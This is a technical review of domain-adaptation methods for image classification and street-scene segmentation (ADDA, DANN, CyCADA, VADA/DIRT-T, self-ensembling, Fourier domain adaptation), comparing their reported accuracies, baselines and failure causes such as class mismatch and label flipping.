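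On the USPS pairs, ADDA beat gradient reversal (DANN) by 12 and 17 points. Its 2-point lead from SVHN to MNIST is much less convincing, because it is about the size of the uncertainty that Tzeng and colleagues report for ADDA's result (±1.8). They also copied DANN's score of 73.9% from Ganin and colleagues, whose source-only network scored 54.9%, compared with 60.1% for the one ADDA started from. Measured from its own baseline, DANN gained 19 points and ADDA gained 16.

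CoGAN builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. It trains a generator for each domain, and the two share the layers that handle high-level content, so the same random input should produce the same digit in both styles. A classifier uses features from the networks that judge the images. CoGAN worked well between MNIST and USPS, slightly beating ADDA in one direction. Tzeng and colleagues could not get it to train on SVHN and MNIST, which they attributed to the large difference between the domains. This was one group's attempt with another group's method, so it shows that training is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

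Tzeng and colleagues, including Hoffman, concluded from the USPS results that the machinery for generating images is "largely irrelevant" to effective adaptation. Later the same year, Hoffman, Tzeng and others proposed such machinery in *CyCADA*. The two positions are compatible if generating images helps with some shifts and not others. But this particular image generator failed on the shift from SVHN to MNIST, where ADDA left the most room for improvement.

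*An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) later tested ADDA on all six ordered pairs of MNIST, USPS and SVHN. ADDA raised target accuracy on five pairs, and significantly on four. The study also tested the adapted models on their source domains, where accuracy barely changed for MNIST and USPS but dropped a lot for SVHN. An extractor adapted to simpler digits may therefore no longer work well on house numbers. ADDA keeps the original source extractor, so users can avoid this loss if they know which domain each image came from.

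### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

A single accuracy figure can hide changes during training. Zhao and colleagues plotted DANN's target accuracy over time on four pairs drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. They converted all images to 16 × 16 pixel greyscale, which removed colour differences, and used the same small network throughout. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training images kept rising.

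Their explanation is that class frequencies differ between the source and target images. Roughly aligning the two sets of features helps at first, but aligning them more closely forces some target images into the wrong class.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues made the mismatch larger. They removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set. In another test, they kept only 0s and 1s in both data sets and removed 70% of the source 0s. The decline became stronger in both tests and was clearly larger than the variation across five runs.

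Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence, because they corrected for the suspected cause, the difference in class frequencies. On their unbalanced version of MNIST and USPS, DANN's accuracy began to fall after a few passes through the data, but it kept rising throughout training when they added weights to correct the frequencies. They also built 100 tasks from random subsets of the MNIST and USPS classes. Weighting improved DANN's best accuracy on all 100, by an average of 6.6 points, and the improvement tended to be larger where the frequencies differed more.

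The damage can be severe enough to make adaptation worse than doing nothing. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) trained on MNIST with all ten digits equally common and adapted to USPS, with either all the digits or only half of them in the target:

| Digits in the target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
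| 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |

In the last two rows, half of the source images belong to digits that are missing from the target. If DANN matches the features perfectly and its classifier makes no mistakes on the source, the classifier must assign half of the target images to those missing digits, so its accuracy can be at most 50%. DANN scored 50.0% on the digits 0 to 4 and far less on 5 to 9, where it must also have mixed up the digits that were present.

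The same paper has an artificial two-class example, with classes split 50/50 in the source and 10/90 in the target. Perfect alignment allows at most 60% accuracy there. DANN scored 59.1%, while the source-only network scored 89.4%.

Relaxed alignment doesn't require the source and target feature distributions to be equal. It lets target features be denser than source features by up to a factor of 1 + β. When half of the digits are missing from the target, each remaining digit is twice as common there as in the source, so β must be at least 1. The version in the table uses β = 4. In each training batch, it compares the target images with only the 20% of source images that the discriminator scores as most target-like. This can leave source images of the missing digits unmatched.

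A large mismatch in class frequencies can reduce DANN's accuracy. It is less certain that this caused the decline on Zhao and colleagues' four original pairs, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the original data sets as fairly balanced, and weighting helped only slightly between the full MNIST and USPS sets.

Ordinary overfitting might instead explain the decline in target accuracy. Ganin and colleagues also saw target accuracy decline slightly late in training on the Office photographs while source accuracy kept improving. The decline became much more obvious when they switched off the domain discriminator, so adversarial training reduced the decline in that experiment rather than causing it. Zhao and colleagues drew source-only accuracy as a flat line, so their plots cannot show whether target accuracy would also have declined without adaptation.

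Differences in class frequencies also leave much of the error unexplained when adapting from SVHN to MNIST. With perfectly aligned features, these differences make the source and target errors add up to at least about 14%. Even if all of that error were on MNIST, it would be only about half of DANN's 26% error in Ganin and colleagues' experiment.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Source-only accuracy from SVHN to MNIST varies widely, and the studies used quite different networks:

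| Study | Network and preprocessing | Source-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ganin and colleagues | Two or three convolutional layers, mean subtracted | 54.9% |
| Tzeng and colleagues | Modified LeNet, a small early CNN | 60.1% |
| Shu and colleagues | Nine convolutional layers | 77.0% |
| Shu and colleagues | The same, with instance normalization | 82.4% |

Shu and colleagues also list other methods' accuracies and each method's gain over its own baseline. Subtracting the gains from the accuracies gives source-only accuracies of 70.1% and 88.3% for two further papers.

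The unadapted network scores 77.0%, higher than both DANN (73.9%) and ADDA (76.0%). Changing the network and its training therefore raised accuracy more than either adaptation method had on the older networks. DANN's 73.9% is 19 points above the lowest baseline in the table and 8.5 points below the highest. The weakness of the early networks may explain much of what looked like domain shift on this pair.

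Source-only baselines for MNIST to MNIST-M agree better, ranging from 52.3% to 59.9% in the same studies. DANN's results vary more. Shu and colleagues list 81.5% from an earlier version of the DANN experiments, compared with 76.7% in the later paper and 94.6% in their own run. All three are well above the baselines, so we can be more confident that alignment helps on MNIST-M than in any estimate of how much.

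The results also call for caution because some researchers use target labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. If accuracy peaks early, a researcher with target labels can report the peak, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues did, while a user without those labels might stop much later. Shu and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 labelled target images.

When target labels are unavailable, the error on held-out source images is the obvious substitute, but it can be a poor guide to target error. In Zhao and colleagues' curves, performance on the source kept improving while target accuracy fell. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) similarly found that choosing settings by source error worked poorly from SVHN to MNIST because of the large gap between the domains.

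Ganin and colleagues used a more careful procedure, called reverse validation, in their experiments on product reviews. They labelled the target examples with the trained classifier, used those guesses to train a second classifier, and tested the second one on held-out source examples with known labels. If the guesses are bad, the second classifier should do badly too. They did not use it for images because searching over settings would have taken too much computing.

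*SKADA-Bench* (2024) tries to make such comparisons realistic. It sets aside some target data and chooses each method's settings by a score that needs no target labels. However, it chooses among several such scores, using for each method the one that gives the highest average target accuracy on the benchmark's real data sets. Target labels therefore still influence the results somewhat, though much less than when researchers use them to tune each task.

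### How later methods changed the picture

By 2018, Shu and colleagues had surpassed these results with DIRT-T, which adds other training losses to domain-adversarial training and then refines the classifier on the target data alone. It reached 99.4% accuracy from SVHN to MNIST, the same as Ganin and colleagues' network trained on the target data. The two data sets still differed in shape and class frequency, so these differences did not make adaptation impossible.

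MNIST to SVHN remained harder, and DIRT-T reached 76.5% on it. *Domain Adaptation Using Pseudo Labels* (2024) still calls that task difficult, but it classes SVHN to MNIST and both USPS pairs as easy and reports about 98% on all three.

*Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes MNIST as an outdated benchmark because many methods now exceed 98% accuracy. Researchers who still use these data sets can make the task harder. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, for example, tests three of the pairs with a limited number of unlabelled target images.

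## Digit experiments that changed the pixels, the aligned layer or the training loss

Domain-adversarial training can fail on a pair of digit data sets for at least three reasons: pixel differences may survive in the features, the features may match overall while target digits end up among the wrong source classes, or training may collapse before it finds a good solution. Experiments that change only the input images, only the layer the discriminator receives or only the training loss help to separate these causes.

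### How CyCADA works

CyCADA, the method of Hoffman and colleagues, translates images first and aligns features afterwards. For SVHN to MNIST, the stages are:

1. Train a classifier on labelled house numbers.
2. Train one network to redraw house numbers in the style of MNIST, and another to redraw MNIST digits as house numbers.
3. Train a new classifier on the redrawn house numbers, using their original labels.
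4. Adjust the new classifier until a discriminator cannot tell its outputs for redrawn house numbers from its outputs for real MNIST digits.

In the second stage, training against a discriminator makes the translations look realistic but doesn't make them keep the content of the source images. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the CycleGAN method that CyCADA builds on, points out that a large enough network could match the source images to the target images in any random order and still produce the target distribution.

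CycleGAN therefore requires that translating an image and then translating it back should return the original. If G translates a source image x into the target style and F translates a target image y into the source style, the penalty is

cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

where the bars add up the absolute differences between pixels.

CyCADA adds a semantic loss, which penalises the translator when the frozen classifier from the first stage labels an image differently after translation. This classifier gets only 67.1% of real MNIST digits right, so even a perfect translation of a house number into a handwritten digit would incur a penalty about a third of the time.

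For digits, the discriminator in the last stage receives the classifier's ten class scores, so the alignment happens at the network's output layer. Hoffman and colleagues updated the classifier only when the discriminator had been right more than 60% of the time on the latest batch, and they stopped training if the discriminator never reached that level during a full pass through the data.

### Translation against feature alignment

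In the 2017 version of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues compared translation alone, translation with feature alignment, and ADDA, whose results they copied from the earlier paper:

| Method | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 82.2% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |
| Translation only | 95.6% | 96.4% | 70.3% |
| Translation and feature alignment | 95.6% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
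| Target-trained | 96.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

From USPS to MNIST, image translation alone beat ADDA by 6 points, and aligning the features as well added almost nothing. We would expect this if ADDA had left pixel differences in place. But the comparison is unfair because Hoffman and colleagues trained on all 7,291 USPS training images, while Tzeng and colleagues gave ADDA only 1,800.

Simple changes to the training images also improve accuracy considerably on this pair. French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, trained an ordinary network on USPS digits that they had randomly shifted, stretched and slanted slightly. Without any adaptation, it classified 92.0% of MNIST correctly, compared with 77.6% when they only added noise to the images. From MNIST to USPS, the same changes gave 96.3% accuracy, slightly more than CyCADA. Much of the difference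 between these data sets may therefore lie in the position and proportions of the digits, which are not low-level properties.

On SVHN to MNIST, the best-known difficult pair, the order is reversed. Pixel translation alone gained only 3 points over no adaptation and did worse than ADDA. If pixel differences were what made feature alignment fail, translating the pixels should have helped more here.

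The 2018 conference version makes the result clearer, because there Hoffman and colleagues also tested feature alignment alone with their own network. It also shows that the earlier figure of 70.3% came from translation without the semantic loss. The shares in the last column follow from the accuracies:

| Version of CyCADA, SVHN → MNIST | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 67.1% | 0% |
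| Translation only, no semantic loss | 70.3% | 10% |
| Translation only | 71.2% | 13% |
| Translation without cycle loss, plus feature alignment | 75.7% | 27% |
| Feature alignment only | 83.8% | 52% |
| Full method | 90.4% | 73% |
| Target-trained | 99.2% | 100% |

With the same network and baseline, feature alignment gained 16.7 points and translation gained 4.1. Feature alignment used only the ten class scores, so its larger gain is hard to reconcile with the argument that aligning the higher layers misses important differences between the images.

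The last step gives the claim some support. Adding image translation to feature alignment raised accuracy by another 6.6 points, so translation could fix errors that feature alignment had left. Some of these errors may have come from differences in colour, blur or texture. But a translator that redraws a printed 4 as a handwritten one also changes its shape, and the experiment does not separate the effect of shape from that of colour, blur or texture.

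Bad translation also did harm. Without the cycle loss, the combined method scored 8 points less than feature alignment with no translation at all.

### Label flipping

Hoffman and colleagues attribute the weak result of translation on SVHN to MNIST to label flipping, in which the translator turns one digit into another. They report that without the semantic loss, CycleGAN diverged on this pair and often flipped labels at random. In their examples, a house number is translated into a convincing MNIST digit of the wrong class and then back into the correct house number. Such a translation passes the discriminator and keeps the cycle loss low, but the next classifier then learns from a picture of a 2 with the label 9.

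Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this freedom is built into the method. Suppose G and F translate perfectly, and let φ be any reversible rearrangement of the source images that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as one that exchanges 2s and 6s. Now apply φ before G on the way out, and undo it after F on the way back. The translated images still have the target distribution, and the round trip still returns the original:

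φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

The new pair of translators therefore also has a perfect score. There is also a proof of the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by such a rearrangement.

Moriakov and colleagues then trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST into MNIST. With no shift between the domains, the network should have left every image unchanged. Instead, it learned something close to a permutation of the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Classes can therefore be mismatched even when the domains have no pixel-level differences. The architecture may have encouraged this, since the network passed every image through a narrow layer and had no shortcut for copying it. Moriakov and colleagues also suspect that architecture strongly affects how often such swaps happen.

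A good reconstruction is also weak evidence because the translator can hide information about the original image in its output. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to translate between aerial photographs and maps. It stored information about the photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people can hardly see. A translator could do the same with digits, drawing a clear 2 that carries enough hidden information to reconstruct the original 9.

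It is less clear how much label flipping lowered CyCADA's accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues write that the semantic loss resolves the problem, yet adding it to translation alone raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. Either many flips remained, or other errors mattered more. The accuracy of 70.3% without the semantic loss doesn't show how many images flipped, because a classifier can tolerate a lot of random mislabelling as long as the correct label remains the most common one for each digit, whereas consistently swapping one digit for another would lower accuracy far more. After full adaptation, the remaining errors were mostly between digits that look alike in handwriting, such as 7s and 1s.

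The semantic loss is one of several ways to restrict the translator. *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds a different loss to discourage flipping, and shows clearer MNIST-style translations of house numbers than two earlier methods.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one matched pair of images can be enough to determine the correct translation. The proof assumes, roughly, that each input pixel affects only a few output pixels, in a pattern that distinguishes the effects of different input pixels. They tested this on MNIST and a copy of MNIST rotated by 90 degrees. CycleGAN and several newer translators changed digits into other digits, although the task was only to rotate them. The typical pixel error was 0.60 for CycleGAN, 0.35 for a method that used the labels of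 all the digits, and 0.20 for their method, which used one matched pair.

The translation experiments therefore suggest that mismatched classes are the main problem on SVHN to MNIST, and unstable training a smaller one. They also show that aligning pixels instead of features does not avoid the mismatch.

### Standardising brightness and contrast

Instance normalization tests the role of pixel differences more directly than a learned translator does, because it cannot turn one digit into another. Shu and colleagues applied it to the input images. For each colour channel of each image, they computed

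normalized pixel = (pixel − channel mean) / channel standard deviation

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Normalization turns a pixel of 0.5 into (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 2. Halving the contrast and adding 0.2 to the brightness changes that pixel to 0.45, the mean to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 0.05, so the normalized value is still 2. Normalization removes any change of brightness or positive rescaling of contrast. But inverting the image reverses the sign of every normalized pixel, so light digits on dark backgrounds still differ from dark digits on light ones.

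They compared raw and normalized images for an unadapted network, for VADA, which is DANN with extra losses against uncertain and fragile predictions, and for its refinement, DIRT-T. Each cell gives accuracy on raw images, then on normalized ones:

| Source → target | Source-only | VADA | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 27.9% → 40.9% | 47.5% → 73.3% | 54.5% → 76.5% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 58.5% → 59.9% | 97.7% → 95.7% | 98.9% → 98.7% |
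| SVHN → MNIST | 77.0% → 82.4% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.9% → 88.6% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.1% → 96.2% |

Normalization raised the SVHN accuracy of a classifier trained only on MNIST by 13 points, so differences in brightness and contrast must have caused some of its errors. It raised VADA's accuracy by almost 26 points, which looks like strong evidence that pixel differences had been limiting feature alignment.

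But the two VADA runs also used different losses. Shu and colleagues switched off the penalty on uncertain predictions for raw images because they found that it quickly led to a degenerate solution. The 26-point difference therefore reflects both normalization and the penalty. DIRT-T used the penalty in both conditions and still did 22 points better on normalized images, but its two runs started from the unequal VADA networks.

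The same penalty worked on normalized images, but training collapsed on raw ones, so the pixel differences hurt performance partly by making training unstable.

Normalization barely helped on MNIST-M, because rescaling a whole channel cannot remove a patterned background. VADA still reached 97.7% accuracy on the raw images, so its extra losses and feature alignment together could handle a large pixel-level shift that normalization could not.

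On the same normalized images, plain DANN gained 20 points from MNIST to SVHN and lost 14 from SVHN to MNIST. The gain means that feature alignment removed some harmful difference that remained after normalization. Shu and colleagues don't report results for their own DANN on raw images, so it is uncertain whether the gain required normalization.

Before adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, most MNIST digits already had features on the correct side of the class boundaries, and adversarial training moved some of them to the wrong side. Remaining pixel differences cannot explain the resulting drop in accuracy, because the unadapted network received the same images. Unequal class frequencies make some errors unavoidable, but these account for less than half of DANN's 31.7% error on MNIST. The rest must come from further mismatches between classes or from training that went wrong.

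### Moving the discriminator to another layer

If alignment at the higher layers misses low-level variation, giving the discriminator an earlier layer should help. Shu and colleagues tested this when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, attaching the discriminator to each of the last eight layers in turn. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the domains apart at that layer and used it to estimate the remaining divergence, where 0 means the classifier found no difference. The accuracies match those of the normalized runs, so the input images appear to have been normalized, which makes 40.9% the source-only baseline.

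| Layer given to the discriminator | Remaining divergence | Source accuracy | Target accuracy, DANN | Target accuracy, VADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling after the sixth convolution | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Dropout | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% | 70.4% |
| Added noise | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% | 73.3% |
| Seventh convolution | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% | 61.5% |
| Eighth convolution | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% | 37.1% |
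| Ninth convolution | 0.353 | 16.4% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Average over the image | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% | 11.6% |
| Class probabilities | 0.001 | 78.0% | 24.7% | 18.4% |

The divergence and source accuracy are DANN's. Dropout switches off random features during training, and the noise layer adds random values to them.

DANN did best when it aligned the earlier layers, reaching 60.3% with the dropout layer. With the seventh convolution it reached 40.0%, slightly less than with no adaptation. This seems to support Hoffman and colleagues.

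The divergence column suggests a different cause. Divergence was 0.012 at the seventh convolution and 0.486 at the earlier dropout layer, so the domains were far better matched at the later layer, even though target classification was far worse. If later alignment had failed to remove the pixel differences, the domains should have remained easy to tell apart there.

Alignment failed most clearly when it was applied to the features averaged over the image, just before the final classification. The domains were almost indistinguishable there and source accuracy was 98.6%, but the model classified only 35.0% of the house numbers correctly. If unequal class frequencies were the only problem, accuracy could still have reached about 86%. Most of the errors must therefore involve digits whose features were matched to the wrong classes, unless the linear test missed some remaining difference between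 the domains. Shu and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way. Placing the discriminator later leaves more layers free to rearrange the target features, so there are more ways to match the distributions wrongly.

Some rows reflect failed training more than any property of the layer. Shu and colleagues exclude the ninth convolution and the class probabilities from their conclusion because training was unstable there. At the ninth convolution, DANN could not classify even the source digits. VADA failed in the same way at each of the last three layers, with source accuracy of at most 25%.

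The experiment also covers less of the network than it seems to. The three earliest positions in the table are pooling, dropout and noise, which have no weights to learn. The same six convolutions come before all three, yet DANN's accuracy varies by almost 8 points between them, so differences of that size may be weak evidence about the effect of depth. The 20-point drop at the seventh convolution is stronger evidence. But Shu and colleagues never attached the discriminator near the input, so they did not test whether alignment there would help further.

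CyCADA's feature alignment worked when applied to the class scores, where DANN did badly in this experiment. The two methods were tested in opposite directions between the data sets and with different networks. CyCADA also started its alignment from a trained classifier and made small, conditional updates. Aligning a late layer can evidently work when the starting classifier is good and the updates are cautious.

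### Keeping class boundaries out of dense regions

VADA changes the training loss but not the images or the aligned layer. It relies on the cluster assumption, which holds that each dense group of images belongs to a single class, so class boundaries should not pass through these groups.

Its first addition to DANN is a penalty on uncertain predictions for target images, called conditional entropy. For one image it is

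entropy = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. A network that hesitates equally between a 3 and an 8 has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives the 3 a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. Images near a boundary tend to get uncertain predictions, so lowering the entropy pushes boundaries away from the target images.

A flexible network could make every prediction confident by bending its decision boundary sharply around individual images, without finding a real gap in the data. VADA therefore adds virtual adversarial training. For each image, it searches for the small change in pixels that alters the prediction most, and penalises the size of that alteration. This encourages predictions to stay stable when an image changes slightly.

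DIRT-T starts from the trained VADA network and discards the source data and the discriminator, so that the classifier no longer has to compromise between the domains. It continues to apply the two penalties to target images and adds a term that keeps each new version of the network close to the previous one. Without that term, accuracy sometimes dropped sharply when adapting from SVHN to MNIST.

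Shu and colleagues added these parts one at a time, on normalized images:

| Training | MNIST → MNIST-M | MNIST → SVHN | SVHN → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.9% | 40.9% | 82.4% |
| DANN | 94.6% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| DANN and entropy penalty | 93.8% | 66.8% | 83.1% |
| VADA | 95.7% | 73.3% | 94.5% |
| VADA, then DIRT-T | 98.7% | 76.5% | 99.4% |

On MNIST-M, where only the pixels differ, VADA improved on DANN by one point, because DANN had already closed most of the gap. On SVHN to MNIST, it improved on DANN by 26 points. VADA did not change the pixels, and neither of its added penalties is designed to make the domains look alike, so DANN's main fault must have been where it put the target digits relative to the class boundaries. This is a form of class mismatch, in which groups of target digits are split between classes or lie across a boundary.

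Neither penalty can correct a complete swap of two classes, so the 99.4% accuracy implies that few such swaps occurred on this pair. It also implies that VADA and DIRT-T did not align the class predictions perfectly, because with unequal class frequencies, perfect alignment would have forced more errors.

From MNIST to SVHN, even the full method misclassified almost a quarter of the digits. Shu and colleagues mention that a noisier version of DIRT-T occasionally reached 87%, but they left it out of their main results because its accuracy varied so much between runs. Unstable training was therefore still part of the problem in this direction.

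Another way to address mismatched classes is to guess the target labels and align each class with its counterpart. *Progressive Feature Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) does this while trying to use only reliable guesses. It raised accuracy on SVHN to MNIST from a source-only baseline of 60.1% to 93.9%, higher than CyCADA, without translating any images. On MNIST to SVHN, it reached only 57.6%, from a baseline of 33.0%. A related method failed to converge on that task, which the paper attributes to poor guessed labels. Class-by-class alignment needs reasonably accurate guesses to start from, which pixel differences can prevent.

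### Self-ensembling and random changes of intensity

French and colleagues dispensed with the domain discriminator altogether. Their method, self-ensembling, trains two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The student learns from source labels by ordinary training. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average:

teacher weights ← 0.99 · teacher weights + 0.01 · student weights

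Both copies then receive the same unlabelled target image with different random noise and distortions, and the student is trained to match the teacher's class probabilities. In the version for harder tasks, a target image is used for this matching only if the teacher gives some class a probability of at least 0.968. The only step that explicitly aligns the features is batch normalization, which uses each domain's own mean and spread because source and target images go through the network in separate batches.

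From SVHN to MNIST, the method reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for an unadapted network trained on the same distorted images. Neither treated colour or contrast specially. The remaining pixel differences evidently did not prevent adaptation in this direction.

Adapting from MNIST to SVHN was much harder. Error on the house numbers fell at first, then rose to high values. French and colleagues recorded the predictions after each pass through the data and found the network gradually labelling almost everything as a 1, the most common digit in SVHN. They suspect that the surplus of 1s made the teacher reinforce that class more often than the others. By the end, the network distinguished house numbers from MNIST digits and labelled all the house numbers 1.

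They added a penalty for very uneven class predictions, which made training stable. The penalty relies on the classes being roughly equally frequent, and they expect it to do harm when the target classes are strongly unbalanced. With the penalty, self-ensembling still classified only 37.5% of the house numbers correctly.

The decisive change was to the pixels. French and colleagues randomly inverted the MNIST digits, multiplied their intensities by a factor between 0.25 and 1.5, and added an offset between −0.5 and 0.5. They chose these ranges to imitate the variation in SVHN. The table gives accuracy on SVHN:

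| Changes to the training images | Source-only | Self-ensembling | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 25.4% | 33.9% | 95.7% |
| Noise, shifts and small distortions | 28.7% | 37.5% | 96.7% |
| The same, plus random intensity changes | 62.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% |

The intensity changes raised source-only accuracy by 33 points, even though they do not depend on which digit an image shows. This gain is the strongest evidence from the digit experiments that low-level differences cause errors. The gain is also consistent with MNIST being too uniform a source, because the altered digits cover more of the conditions found in SVHN. Changing only the MNIST images was enough for good results, and changing the SVHN images in the same way added little.

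Inversion may account for part of the gain. Instance normalization, which leaves polarity unchanged, raised Shu and colleagues' source-only accuracy on this pair by only 13 points, from a similar starting level. However, French and colleagues used a different network and did not test inversion separately, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Self-ensembling added 35 points with the intensity changes but only 9 without them. French and colleagues suggest that the method can spread correct labels to similar target images only if the domains are similar enough for some early target predictions to be right. If so, pixel differences cause errors in the early predictions, and training on those predictions makes the class mismatch worse.

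French and colleagues showed that pixel differences matter when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, but they did not run DANN on the MNIST digits with altered intensities. Their experiment therefore does not show whether adversarial alignment would succeed once those differences were gone.

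## Street scenes and vehicles: pixel translation and feature alignment compared

Hoffman and colleagues found that aligning features helped more than translating images when adapting from SVHN digits to MNIST, but translation did better on street scenes, at least by the usual measure.

The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a label such as road, car or traffic sign. Labelling real photographs by hand is slow and expensive, while a game engine can supply labelled images cheaply. In the standard test, a network therefore learns from GTA5, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and is then tested on 500 real street photographs from Cityscapes, using the same 19 classes.

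Fine appearance probably matters more in segmenting street scenes than in classifying a single object. A classifier can combine evidence from the whole picture, so a few misleading patches may not change its answer, whereas in segmentation every misread patch is an error. Road and sidewalk are both flat grey surfaces, and up close they may differ only in texture and a slight change of shade, which a game also renders differently from a camera. Yang and Soatto (2020) add in *FDA* that aligning high-level features can be counterproductive for segmentation, because the representations are more complex and adversarial training is hard to stabilise.

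The shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes includes differences in content as well as low-level appearance. Hoffman and colleagues note that trains and bicycles are poorly represented in GTA5.

### Two ways of scoring the same labels

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label. The more common score, mIoU, starts from the intersection over union (IoU) of each class:

IoU = correctly labelled pixels / (true pixels + predicted pixels − correctly labelled pixels)

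The mIoU is the plain average of this over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Pixel accuracy and mIoU can rank methods differently. Suppose an image has 900 road pixels and 100 bicycle pixels. A network that labels everything as road has a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its IoU is 90% for road and 0% for bicycle, so its mIoU is 45%. Another network labels all the bicycle pixels correctly but mislabels 120 road pixels as bicycle. Its pixel accuracy is lower, at 88%, but its mIoU is higher, at 66%.

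Something similar happened in CyCADA's results with DRN-26, a 26-layer CNN. The shares of the gap closed follow from the scores:

| Method | mIoU | Share of gap closed | Pixel accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 21.7 | 0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Feature alignment | 31.7 | 22% | 78.4% | 50% |
| Pixel translation | 37.0 | 33% | 75.4% | 41% |
| Both | 39.5 | 39% | 82.3% | 62% |
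| Target-trained | 67.4 | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |

Pixel translation led by 5.3 points on mIoU, and feature alignment led by 3 points on pixel accuracy. The IoU of individual classes explains the reversal:

| Class | Source-only | Feature alignment | Pixel translation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 42.7 | 78.1 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Sidewalk | 26.3 | 31.1 | 24.7 | 33.1 |
| Traffic sign | 6.9 | 20.9 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
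| Rider | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Bicycle | 1.4 | 5.9 | 28.7 | 20.4 |

Feature alignment was better on only three classes (road, sidewalk and building), but these cover much of a typical street image. Pixel translation was better on the other 16, which include most of the small and rare classes as well as the larger vegetation and sky classes. Feature alignment's advantage in pixel accuracy probably came mostly from the road.

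One plausible reason is that common classes also dominate the discriminator's training. Most features in a street image come from large surfaces, so matching those lowers the adversarial loss the most, and the few bicycle features have little effect on it. When Hoffman and colleagues added feature alignment to pixel translation, IoU rose by 15 points for road and fell by 8 for bicycle. If this explanation is right, the alignment mismatches classes by placing features of rare target classes among those of common source classes.

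The reversal also depends on the network. With an older network based on VGG16, feature alignment and pixel translation had almost the same pixel accuracy, 82.5% and 82.8%.

### What the translation changed

Hoffman and colleagues found that translation changed colour most, because the game is much more vivid than Cityscapes. The translator also smoothed the road, which is rough and blemished in the game and fairly uniform in the photographs. Both changes are low-level, but the translator also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the picture, so it changed content as well as appearance.

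The street-scene experiments did not use the semantic loss, which penalises changes of class, because it needed too much memory. Translation still worked better than it had from SVHN to MNIST. This may be because both sets of street images have a similar layout, with the road below and the sky above, so the translator could match the target without turning one class into another.

A second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes, with autumn as the source and winter as the target. Pixel translation alone raised pixel accuracy from 82.3% to 92.1%. It reached an mIoU of 63.3, compared with 59.6 for an earlier adversarial method from the same group. The translator put snow on the sidewalks but not on the road, although SYNTHIA's winter scenes have snow on both. Hoffman and colleagues took this as a sign that the translator had learned to tell road from sidewalk without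 labels.

These results support their claim better than the digit experiments do. For most classes, changing the pixels fixed errors that remained after feature alignment. The results do not show how much of that remaining error came from low-level differences, because a learned translator can change almost anything in an image.

### Swapping only the low frequencies

Yang and Soatto tested a much more limited change that involves no learning. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, Fourier domain adaptation, works as follows:

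1. Take a labelled source image and a randomly chosen target image, and compute the Fourier transform of each colour channel.
2. Replace the amplitudes of the source image's lowest-frequency waves with those of the target image.
3. Keep all the source phases and the remaining source amplitudes.
4. Convert the result back into an image and train on it with the original source labels.

In symbols, with A for amplitude, P for phase and F⁻¹ for the inverse transform,

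new image = F⁻¹( M · A(target) + (1 − M) · A(source), P(source) )

M is 1 inside a small square around the lowest frequencies and 0 elsewhere. If a broad wave has amplitude 10 in the game image and 4 in the photograph, the swap changes its amplitude in the game image to 4 and keeps its position. The swap transfers overall brightness, colour balance and broad contrast, and leaves edges and fine texture nearly unchanged.

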